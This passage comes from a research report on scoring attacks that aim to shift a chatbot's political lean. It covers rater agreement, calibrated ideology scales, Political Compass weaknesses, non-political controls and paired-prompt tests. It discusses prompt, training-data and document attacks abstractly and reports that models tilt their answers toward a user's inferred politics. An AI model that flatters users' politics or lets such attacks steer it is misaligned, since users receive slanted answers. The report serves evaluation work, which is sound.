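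Cost is the other limit. Hall considered surveys of this size too expensive to run regularly, and a tester comparing ten attacks would need new ratings for each one.

### How much readers agree

If readers are the instrument, it matters whether they give similar readings. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who label answers "slanted" or "not slanted" will often agree by luck. Suppose each of them calls 80 out of 100 answers slanted. If they chose at random, both would say "slanted" for about 64 answers and both would say "not slanted" for about 4, so they would agree 68% of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this:

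kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two readers agree on 76 answers, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25, which means they achieved a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two readers. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also handle missing ratings and count a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a complete reversal.

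Agreement scores for political bias are usually low. For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) collected 1,700 sentences from left-wing, right-wing and centrist American news outlets and had ten crowd workers label each one as biased or impartial. They told the 784 workers to leave their personal preferences aside. Fleiss's kappa was 0.21, and 149 sentences had no majority label. Workers with similar political views agreed with each other more, especially liberals. Liberals outnumbered conservatives and centrists in the pool, so the majority labels probably lean toward what liberals consider biased.

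A kappa of 0.21 would be alarming if a tester relied on a single reader, but the average of many readers is much steadier. If r is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we treat the kappa of 0.21 as a rough value for r, the reliability of the average rating is about 0.73 for ten readers and 0.93 for fifty. But as with a panel of LLM judges, averaging doesn't remove errors that the readers share, so adding liberals to a liberal panel only gives a more precise estimate of how liberals judge slant.

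It is plainly easier to judge whether a text supports a given claim than whether it is biased, and the narrower question seems to produce better agreement. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, had 398 crowd workers label 2,050 extracts from news articles, with eight judgments per extract. The workers marked whether each extract agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the claim that global warming is a serious concern. Alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds, and most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. The comparison with *MBIC* is rough because its statistics and labels are different.

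Workers' politics still had a small effect. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other workers to say that an extract agreed with the claim. If other workers chose "agree" 40% of the time, Republicans would choose it about 42% of the time. Luo and colleagues had expected a difference in this direction, reasoning that someone sceptical of global warming more readily hears a sentence as raising the alarm. On its own, the effect would barely change an attack score.

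Agreement was worse in a Dutch dataset. Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019), in *DpgMedia2019*, asked newspaper subscribers how partisan they found articles they had read. Alpha was 0.142, and rose only to 0.180 after the researchers removed unreliable annotators and unsuitable articles. But they found no significant difference in ratings between annotators with different politics.

That is weaker evidence of political agreement than it sounds, because the subscribers chose which articles to rate. People on the left and right may have rated different articles, so similar percentages overall don't show that they would rate the same article alike. The comparison is also of little use for judging the extremes, since people who called themselves extreme-right made up only 0.14% of the sample. *Whose truth is it anyway* describes a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands, with a close replication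 in the United States, in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge could affect how they judged political stances.

The datasets show that an agreement statistic can't identify the cause of a disagreement. The climate workers agreed fairly well even though their judgments differed detectably by party, while the Dutch subscribers agreed poorly without an obvious party difference.

### When readers know who is speaking

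Some disagreement comes from what readers know about who wrote a text. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed all party names and attached one of four party labels, or none, at random. A coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", or the same sentence beginning "We Greens" or "We Social Democrats". Ten coders marked each statement as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration.

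Because the labels were random, any effect had to come from the label rather than from what the party had written. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) reproduces estimates in which the Green label multiplied the odds that coders would give a statement a more favourable code by about 2.6, and the label of the far-right Freedom Party roughly halved them. The labels of the two centrist parties had almost no effect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also found signs that coders relied on the label mainly when the statement was ambiguous, as fluent, hedged chatbot answers often are.

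Replacing the coders with language models would not have solved the problem. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to four models from OpenAI and Meta, and even the centrist labels affected the models' codes. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers used statements on less divisive topics. This suggests that labels matter where readers already expect a party to take a certain side.

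Readers can treat a chatbot's name like a party label. In the control group of an experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT is biased against their party. Someone who holds that view and sees the name above an answer may rate the chatbot's reputation along with the text. Hiding the name from readers, as from an LLM judge, takes little away from an attack test because the name is the same before and after the attack. This holds even if reputation is part of the slant perceived by real users, who know which chatbot they are using.

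Party names inside an answer are harder to deal with. If an attacked model starts attributing its arguments to Republicans, readers may rate the answer as further right even if the arguments haven't changed. A tester could measure this effect with the Austrian design, by showing some readers the original answer and others the same answer with the attribution removed or switched to the other party. The difference in ratings would show how much of the perceived shift comes from the names.

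### Which disagreements a tester can fix

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, separates two kinds of disagreement that call for different responses. Resolvable disagreement can be reduced by better design. It comes from overlapping or vague categories, incomplete material, instructions or answer formats that limit what people can express, and differences in competence on tasks with a checkable answer. Irreducible disagreement comes from annotators' social and political identities. These annotators have understood the task and read the text properly but still evaluate it differently.

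The low agreement in the Dutch study looks at least partly resolvable. Yeh and colleagues say one reason for the low alpha is that they added their questions to an existing survey and kept the instructions short to avoid burdening people. Some of the disagreement about global warming looks resolvable too. One of the extracts that divided workers most was "The global warming debate is over", which they saw without the rest of the article and which could come from a scientist or from someone dismissing the subject. In an attack test, readers should see the user's question and the complete answer, which would settle many cases like this.

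The minimum-wage answers from the start of the report are different because readers can disagree about them even after reading every word. If an answer puts the lost jobs first, a conservative may think it leads with the main result, while a liberal may think it buries the main result. The tester could raise agreement by telling readers which fact belongs first, but would then be deciding what counts as slanted, which defeats the purpose of letting readers decide. The tester should instead report each group's ratings separately.

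A majority vote on a political disagreement gives the opinion of whichever group is larger. Reporting each group's results separately avoids this, but when readers were merely confused, it makes noise look like a political divide. Sirotkina describes political disagreement and confusion as lying on a continuum, and the same item can involve both.

Sirotkina's data, about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, can be used to check whether disagreement between groups is mostly stable or mostly sampling noise. One can split the members of each party into two random halves, calculate the gap between the average Democratic and Republican ratings of each image in each half, and see whether the same images have large gaps both times. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.74 for party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. The party gap was therefore mostly a stable difference in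 how the two groups saw each image, while the age and gender gaps were mostly sampling noise.

A tester can run the same check on chatbot answers, but a real difference between groups will look like noise if too few people rate each answer. The party gaps were measured with roughly thirty Democrats and thirty Republicans per image, while an age group might have had only seven to ten people. The tester also needs to know the readers' politics. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* recommends collecting annotators' demographic information whatever the task.

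### Reporting the shift for each group

Reporting results separately for each group of raters can make their disagreement look much less serious for an attack test. In an invented example, Democrats and Republicans rate a model's answers on a scale from negative (left) to positive (right), and the attacker wants to move the answers to the right. The table gives the ratings for this attack, then for a second one with a different outcome.

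| Attack and readers | Mean before | Mean after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, Democrats | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| First attack, Republicans | −1.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| First attack, pooled | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Second attack, Democrats | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Second attack, Republicans | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Second attack, pooled | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

In the first attack, Democrats and Republicans disagree by more than a point about where neutral lies. Democrats rate the original answers as nearly neutral and the answers after the attack as leaning right. Republicans rate the original answers as clearly left-wing and the later ones as still leaning left. If success meant that the ratings crossed zero, the attack would succeed with Democrats and fail with Republicans. But both groups report a rightward shift of about the same size, 1.0 and 0.8 points, so the tester can say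 with some confidence that the answers moved.

The pooled figure of 0.9 is a fair summary here as long as the mix of readers stays the same. Suppose Democrats and Republicans rate the original answers in equal numbers, but 70% of the people who rate the second batch are Democrats. Even if the attack did nothing, the pooled mean would go from −0.8 to −0.56, because 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−1.4) = −0.56. The tester would report a rightward shift of 0.24 caused entirely by the change in the mix of readers. The tester can prevent this by fixing the proportions in advance or weighting the groups equally afterwards.

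The second attack is the dangerous one because the average rating can hide its effect. Suppose it makes the model quote a Republican president at length and then dispute each quotation. Democrats may mainly notice the long quotations and see a shift to the right, while Republicans mainly notice the rebuttals and see a shift to the left. The pooled mean would stay the same, and a tester who looked only at that number would conclude that the attack had no effect. Yet both groups saw a large change and disagreed about its direction, which a single score can't show.

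Real ratings can cancel out in the same way, as they did in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study that was not designed to test attacks. In it, 7,434 Americans rated their approval, from 0 to 1, of answers to questions on 20 divisive issues. The questions came from Reddit posts, and the raters weren't told which model had written the answers. Answers that GPT-5.4 wrote from the conservative side averaged 0.74 among readers on that side of the issue and 0.48 among readers on the liberal side. Its answers from the liberal side averaged 0.47 among conservative-side readers and 0.75 among liberal-side readers. Both sets average 0.61 when the two sides are weighted equally, so an attack that turned the first set of answers into the second would leave pooled approval unchanged.

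Approval and perceived slant should be interpreted differently. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a slant attack should push the two sides' approval in opposite directions. The useful number is the gap between them, which here goes from +0.26 to −0.28. Ratings of perceived slant should normally move in the same direction for both sides, as in the first invented attack. If they move in opposite directions, that is a sign that the two sides are reacting to different things in the text.

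Readers may not separate an answer's bias from their approval of it. Stray and colleagues asked readers about approval, bias, fairness and other qualities, and the ratings correlated so strongly that the researchers treat them as measuring one underlying reaction, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval". Readers rated answers written entirely from their own side as about as fair as balanced ones; the average difference was at most 2%. If the same is true of attacks, people would under-report a shift toward their own side. That could explain the smaller Republican shift in the first example.

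The results from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall are more encouraging. Democrats recognised a left slant in most models, and in *AI's Political Architecture* readers of every political group rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that leaned their way. The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. Asking which side an answer favours is better for an attack test because readers have to name a direction, whereas asking whether the answer is fair invites them to judge whether they like it.

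Reporting by group also takes more readers. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 100 people from each party rate each batch, one answer per person. Each group's shift then has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, which is small enough to confirm the shifts of 1.0 and 0.8 but far too large to establish that Democrats saw a larger shift than Republicans. Measuring that 0.2-point difference with a margin of error of 0.2 would take about 865 people from each party for each batch, or nearly 3,500 in all.

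Party isn't always the right way to divide readers, either. Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue and found that opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general liberal–conservative divide. If an attack targeted answers about the death penalty, Democrats and Republicans might report similar shifts while supporters and opponents of executions report very different ones. Testers could check for this by asking each reader's own position on the issue.

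## Placing the model on a calibrated ideology scale

Even when Democrats and Republicans report the same shift, the tester still has to explain how large a shift of 0.9 points is. An LLM judge's scores have the same problem. A score of +2 on a scale from −10 to +10 means nothing politically until the tester knows what a typical Republican voter or a typical senator would score. For this reason, the third view is that testers should place the model on a calibrated ideology scale.

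Scores are interpreted by comparison with a reference population, the people whose answers fix the scale. If strong Democrats average −3 and weak Democrats −1, a tester can report that an attack moved a model from the position of a strong Democrat to that of a weak one. Anyone who follows American politics can understand that result, and the tester doesn't have to define a neutral answer. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue against using the term "political bias" because it usually means a deviation from neutrality, which is not well defined. They instead measure ideology, which they define as the pattern of positions a model expresses, whether or not it has anything like beliefs.

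The scale also removes the need for a rater to interpret the model's prose, because the model answers yes or no to questions that people have already answered.

### How votes and survey answers become a scale

The scale is built from a table with a row for each person and a column for each vote or survey question. People are placed close together if they often give the same answers and far apart if they rarely do. Researchers don't have to label each bill as left-wing or right-wing, because the voting patterns show which bills divide the two sides.

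A common way to turn the table into positions is item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) uses its two-parameter logistic model on votes in the US House of Representatives. The model is

P(yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here yᵢⱼ is person i's answer to question j, coded 1 if conservative and 0 if liberal. P is the probability of the conservative answer, and exp is the exponential function. θᵢ is the person's position on the scale. The question's difficulty, βⱼ, is the position at which someone is equally likely to give either answer. Its discrimination, αⱼ, is how sharply the question separates people on either side of that point.

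If a question has β = 0.5 and α = 1.5, someone at −1 gives the conservative answer about 10% of the time, and someone at +2 about 90% of the time. For a second question with the same β but an α of only 0.3, the rates would be 39% and 61%, so its answer would be weak evidence of the person's politics. Item response theory therefore gives the first question more weight, whereas a simple count of conservative answers treats the two alike.

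A computer finds the values of θ, α and β that make the recorded answers most probable. To add a language model, the tester keeps every α and β fixed and looks for the θ that best fits the model's answers. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers political attitudes in 155 countries, publishes its question parameters so that others can place new surveys on the same scale without refitting it. To test an attack, the tester needs to estimate θ with and without it, using the same questions and parameters both times.

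A score has no meaning on its own because the formula's predictions depend only on α(θ − β). Adding 5 to every θ and every β leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every θ and β while halving every α. The answers alone therefore can't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, and researchers must set both by convention. For their scale of Supreme Court justices, Aldahoul and colleagues put Antonin Scalia on the positive side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative side.

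### The same models beside legislators, judges and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 language models with members of the U.S. House, Supreme Court justices and American voters. For each comparison, they told the models to pretend to belong to that group, then asked them to vote on real bills, decide real cases or answer real survey questions. Each comparison includes all but a few of the models.

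| Reference population | What the models answered | Method | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | W-NOMINATE, a standard method for legislative votes | Mostly between the parties on the main dimension, liberal on a second one linked to civil rights |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | Item response theory | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, some near the centre |
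| 60,000 voters | 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study | Principal component analysis | All on the Democratic side, some well beyond the average strong Democrat |

Principal component analysis, the method in the last row, finds the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation between people. Here, that sum captured 32% of the variation in the 46 answers.

The same models look moderate beside legislators and strongly liberal beside voters, partly because the reference populations differ. Members of Congress nearly always vote with their party, which leaves a wide gap between the two parties, and a model that sides with each party some of the time falls in that gap. If a tester reports only that an attack left a model "between the parties", that result depends on how Congress votes as much as on how the model answers.

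But the models' order also changed, which a change of reference population alone wouldn't cause. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in the comparison with legislators and among the most liberal in the comparison with voters. Phi 3.5 MoE moved in the opposite direction. The comparisons also used different questions, assigned roles and statistical methods, and the questions probably mattered a great deal. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or court case rarely makes clear which side is liberal. On court cases, the typical model split almost evenly between the majority positions of the two groups of justices. A respondent who can't tell which side is liberal will land near the middle, just as a real moderate would.

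Another weakness of the scale for justices is that the researchers fitted it to 16 justices and 40 models together, so the models outnumbered the people who were supposed to give the scale its meaning. For 305 of the 1,749 cases, there were no recorded votes by individual justices, so only the models' answers could determine the parameters for those cases. Including models in the fit matters little for the voter scale, where 41 models joined 60,000 people. In an attack test, though, the tester should fit the scale to people alone, so that the attacked model's answers don't affect the scale used to measure them.

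### An attack's effect as a share of the partisan gap

Once the scale is fixed, the tester can express an attack's effect as a share of the distance between two known groups:

share of gap = d × (score after − score before) / (strong Republican average − strong Democrat average)

The factor d sets the sign of the shift, as before. The share does not depend on the zero point or unit the researchers chose, because both cancel out.

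A comparison in the same study gives a sense of what a large share looks like. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. Each version answered the survey questions five times in each of two answer orders. The researchers scored each version's most common answers on a dimension they had fitted to voters alone.

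On the 2022 questions, the tuned models clustered around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat at −3.06. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2, which is about 7.26 points to the right of strong Democrats. Qwen 2.5 7B had moved 3.4 points to the left, or 47% of that gap. Falcon 3 had moved 2.9 points (40%), and Llama 3.1 70B had moved 1.0 point (14%).

Suppose an attack moves a tuned model from −2.7 to −2.0. That is about 10% of the gap, or roughly a fifth of the distance that tuning moved Qwen. Describing the shift this way is far more informative than reporting "0.7 points", and it allows comparisons across surveys, which raw points don't. On the 2024 questions, the average strong Democrat scored −2.53, so a point did not mean quite the same thing as before.

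Qwen's 47% is a useful but rough measure. Two of the three base models scored within about a point of voters who lean toward neither party, and all three gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. They may have answered with little regard to politics, in which case part of the 3.4 points reflects the model becoming consistent rather than moving from moderate to liberal views. The researchers excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it chose the first option on every question.

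A model that already leans one way also has fewer answers that an attack can shift further in that direction. When the researchers coded conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1, the models' answers had an average variance of 0.60. A left-leaning model with that variance gives about 38 liberal answers and 8 conservative ones, so a leftward attack could change at most 8 answers, while a rightward attack could change 38. A tester who compares attacks in the two directions should therefore report how many answers each attack could have changed.

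### Parties and fine-tuned models as reference points

American voters are a poor reference population for measuring how an attack shifts a model's answers about Dutch politics. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, built scales for three European countries from parliamentary votes. They collected 2,701 Dutch motions with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 Norwegian motions with the votes of 9, and 2,480 Spanish motions with the votes of 10. Models saw only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for it. They voted for or against each motion, and could also abstain on Spanish ones.

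The researchers then connected the votes to the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on economic left and right and on a cultural dimension from libertarian to traditional. They fitted a regression to predict each party's expert ratings from its votes and applied it unchanged to the models' votes. When they left out each party in turn and predicted its ratings from the others, the votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation. The models had no influence on the scale, so this design avoids the problem with the justices.

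The models scored between the centre-left and the centre in all three countries, but the Dutch scores may be misleading. The models agreed most often with left-wing parties, including the Party for the Animals and the GroenLinks–PvdA alliance, which both score about 1 or 2 on the cultural dimension. Yet the regression put the models at about 5 or 6, near moderate and mildly traditional parties, probably because it was fitted to a few parties that vote in disciplined blocs. A model whose votes follow no party's pattern gets a prediction near the average of all parties, even if it agrees most often with the left. An attack that made a model's votes more erratic could therefore appear to move it toward the centre.

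Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions. To check for this, a tester can score an imaginary respondent who votes "for" every time and see which parties that respondent agrees with most.

The same benchmark also shows how little it can take to change a vote. The researchers repeated each motion with a claim that a particular party had proposed it, and measured the change in the model's support. GPT-4o mini became clearly less supportive of motions attributed to right-wing parties in all three countries. If an attack's prompt or documents mention a party, some of the measured shift may be a reaction to the name. (The models in this study are now old or small, so its method is more useful than its placements.)

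In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used other models as reference points instead of people. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5 and of the small Llama 3.2 1B, then put 105 political statements to these four models and the two originals. The models answered in free text, and another language model sorted each answer into one of four levels of agreement or marked it as a refusal to take a position.

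They fitted two item response models. The first used the two-parameter formula to estimate how readily each language model avoided answering. (Their printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator where the standard one has a plus.) The second estimated the political lean of the remaining answers and let the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" vary between statements.

The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position on 92.55% of statements, compared with 0.42% for its left-leaning version and 1.66% for its right-leaning one. The original Llama avoided 55.02%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the bias of unmodified models by forcing them to answer. For attack tests, the most valuable part of this work is that it measures avoidance separately from lean. The original GPT-3.5's measured lean was based on about 8 of the 105 statements. If an attack makes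 such a model answer all of them, its score can change just because 97 more statements count. The tester should report the change in refusals separately and compare lean on the statements the model answered both before and after the attack.

Their scale is not based on a human population, though, so a score halfway between the original and the right-leaning version means only halfway to whatever that particular training produced. The 630 answers to each statement also came from only six models, which is very few respondents for estimating the properties of 105 questions.

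### The Political Compass Test and the need for a non-political control

Many studies of language models use a ready-made questionnaire, the Political Compass Test. Respondents agree or disagree with 62 propositions and receive an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10. The test isn't calibrated in the sense of this section, because its makers chose the weights and have not published them, and no reference population defines the midpoint.

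In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points per proposition on average, and the social score by 0.47. The economic score is therefore noisier, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points for a respondent who answers at random, compared with 1.2 for the social score.

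Random answers average zero on both axes, so a model that answers at random looks like a centrist. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested scored exactly as a respondent who ignored the content would. Most models start on the left of this test, so an attack that only damaged a model's ability to answer would move its score to the right and could be mistaken for a political shift. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score +4.36 toward authoritarian without expressing any political view.

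Translation is another source of error. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the test's official versions in different languages may not measure quite the same thing. Scores from different languages are therefore not directly comparable.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report the most serious problem for attack tests in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, a political and a non-political one for each of four tasks such as summarisation and question answering. They then gave the models the test nearly 2,700 times with varying prompts and settings. If the test measured political views, the political datasets should have changed the scores more often than the non-political ones, but they did not.

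Across four models, four tasks and two scores, training on non-political text produced a significant change in 26 of 32 cases, and training on political text did so in 24 of 32. Kamal and colleagues remark that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. Their tally ignores the size and direction of the changes, so political data may still have had larger or more consistent effects. But if a tester fine-tunes a model on partisan text and its score moves, that alone doesn't show that the attack succeeded, because non-political text might have moved the score too.

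An attack test therefore needs a control that changes the model in the same way without the politics:

net effect = shift under the attack − shift under the control

The control for an attack through training data is the same amount of training on non-political text in a similar style. The control for a prompt attack is an instruction of similar length on a different topic, and the control for tampered documents is an equal number of irrelevant documents.

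Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) show in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* how much a control can change the result. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. Besides the Political Compass Test, they used OpinionsQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans in Pew Research Center surveys. In the table, a positive OpinionsQA score means the model's answers were closer to the Democrats'.

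| Training data | Compass economic score | Shift to the right | OpinionsQA score | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.38 | | +0.047 | |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | 4.88 | +0.034 | 0.013 |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | 4.38 | +0.008 | 0.039 |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −1.62 | +0.072 | −0.025 |

On the Political Compass Test, the right-leaning data moved the score a lot, but the balanced data moved it even further, so the net effect is −0.50, in the wrong direction. On OpinionsQA, the net effect is 0.026, two-thirds of the original shift. Only OpinionsQA, which is calibrated to real Democrats and Republicans, distinguished the two kinds of training. This is one experiment on one model, but it is good evidence for using a calibrated scale instead of an uncalibrated one like the compass. The left-leaning model also scored −10, the end of the compass, so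 the test could not have registered a stronger leftward attack.

The balanced data was still about economics, and Graham and colleagues suggest that it leaned right relative to GPT-4.1's starting position. Ideally, a tester would run a balanced control like this one to check whether the data's partisan slant mattered, and a non-political control to check whether its subject did.

A test that compares a model's answers with the positions of named parties still needs a control. Graham and colleagues also used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties. Right-leaning training raised the model's agreement with the free-market FDP from 48.9% to 63.2%, while balanced training, the control, raised it to 54.9%. Right-leaning training also raised agreement with the far-right AfD from 24.2% to 33.7%, but balanced training raised it to 34.1%. Without the control, a tester who looked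 only at the AfD result would have attributed the increase to the partisan slant of the training data.

### Whether forced choices predict open answers

Ideology scales mostly rely on forced choices, and a model's choice depends on details that would hardly affect a person's, such as the order of the options. Graham and colleagues gave their models 159 pairs of answers, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning answer 61% of the time when it came second and 78% of the time when it came first. After right-leaning training, the figures were 23% and 62%. Training had strengthened the model's preference for the first option, so subtracting the score before training from the score after didn't remove the effect of order. The measured shift was 38 percentage points with the right-leaning answer always first, and 27 when averaged over both orders.

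*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that correcting for the position of the options can leave a model's political answers statistically random. Testers should present every question in both orders, with and without the attack.

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

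One sentence about the user thus moved all six models across the partisan midline. A scale measures a model's position when it answers a particular questioner, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that models usually infer that the questioner in these tests is a researcher or pollster. A tester can hold the questioner constant, but a shift measured that way may not hold for a user whose politics the model can infer.

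Assigned roles raise a similar doubt. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their voter prompt, dropped the instruction to pretend, and asked models to answer "as an LLM". Agreement with the original answers averaged a kappa of about 0.7 for the first two changes and above 0.6 for the third, although several models refused to take positions in the third. The researchers consider their placements robust, and they probably are robust enough for comparing a model with the two parties. But if a model's answers split evenly between the two options, a kappa of 0.7 means about 15% of them changed, or 7 of the 46. An attack that changed fewer answers than that could be indistinguishable from a change of wording.

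More detailed roles can be even less stable. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) had models imitate real people from Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policies. Each prompt gave the person's position on a numbered left-right scale. Adding the labels "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends changed between 20.5% and 28.1% of the models' choices. In Chile, the labels raised the correlation between the imitated and real left-right divides over the policies from −0.44 to +0.41.

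Tam (2026) argues in *The Neutral Mask* that a forced choice may not reflect what users see. Tam gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left and sometimes right, while the tuned model gave balanced answers throughout. On this evidence, tuning made the model more neutral, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues found that tuning moved models to the position of strong Democrats.

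Tam attributes the conflict to the test format. A model that has to agree or disagree can't reply that there are arguments on both sides, and its forced answers may happen to be ones these tests code as progressive. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the forced answers meaningless. Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 real political questions from ChatGPT users to five newer models and had three LLM judges classify the answers. Between 64% and 80% of each model's answers were neutral, as Tam's account would suggest, but every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, which is consistent with the survey results.

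So the direction carried over to open answers, but the size and the order of the models did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three most conservative models on the voter scale but only in the middle of the five here. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues similarly found a correlation of only 0.58 between multiple-choice and free-text scores. Debevc and colleagues found that even letting a model write a free answer before it picked an option changed its position on the compass.

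Forced answers also don't show how a model frames an issue or what it leaves out, so either of the two minimum-wage answers from the start of the report could come from a model that supports the increase when it has to choose. A tester can use the scale to measure how far a model's stated positions have moved, but should also score open answers to the same questions.

### When a question works differently for a model

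Comparing a model with voters also assumes that the questions measure the same thing in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems human tests, treats it as necessary for comparing scores between populations. In the formula above, it means each question has the same α and β for models as for people.

The scale could miss an attack's effect if the model's answers change in a way that voters' answers seldom do. Among American voters, the left tends to support stricter gun laws and the right tends to support more police. A model that has learned to favour whatever sounds safer might support both. If an attack made it more cautious, its answers would move left on guns and right on policing, and θ might hardly change.

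A direct test would estimate a second set of parameters from models' answers and compare it with the human set. This takes many respondents with varied politics, which models don't easily provide. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had models imitate hundreds of real people, and in the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was only 0.4% to 10.5% of that of the real people's. With so little spread, there is hardly any basis for estimating how well a question separates left from right.

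A tester can still check whether an attack's effect looks like movement along the human scale. In the two-parameter model, a small change in θ alters the probability of a conservative answer by about α × P × (1 − P) times that change. The answers most likely to flip are therefore those to questions that separate people sharply (high α) and on which the model was nearly evenly split (P near 0.5). If a rightward attack raises θ by half a point, the tester can calculate the expected change for each question and compare it with the actual one. If answers flipped on questions where the formula predicts little change but not on those where it predicts the most, "half a point to the right" describes the attack's effect poorly, and the tester should report the answers question by question.

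## Testing whether opposing sides are treated alike

To place a model on an ideology scale, a tester has to choose a reference population, and anyone who disputes the choice can dispute the result. The fourth view of scoring, the equal-treatment test, avoids that choice. The tester sends the model matched requests from opposing sides and compares the answers. If the model writes a persuasive essay for one side and a few grudging sentences for the other, the tester can see that it has treated them differently without having to locate the political centre.

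The main attraction of this test is that people don't have to agree on much to use it. A supporter and an opponent of rent control who design a test together probably won't agree on what a neutral answer about it looks like, since each thinks the evidence favours their own side. But both can accept that the model should put the same effort into a tenant's request for a letter supporting rent control and a landlord's request for one opposing it.

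Governments can't easily settle the question by defining neutrality themselves. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* describes a US executive order demanding that companies doing business with the government provide chatbots free from political bias. But the order's definition of bias points to supporting the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity programmes. A tester who adopted that definition might have to change what counts as neutral after every change of government. The two rent-control letters would still be a fair test whichever government was in power.

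Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, define bias more generally as applying a standard to one side and not to the other. By this definition, a strong opinion isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who hates cats is not biased against cats if they hate all animals equally.

One objection is that the two sides of a pair may not deserve the same treatment. For example, Phan and colleagues pair the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes, and many people would expect a fair model to criticise one of them more. Whether equal treatment amounts to neutrality is a separate dispute, but the objection matters less when testing an attack than when auditing an ordinary model, because a difference that the facts justify should be present both before and after the attack, and so cancel out when the two results are compared.

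### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

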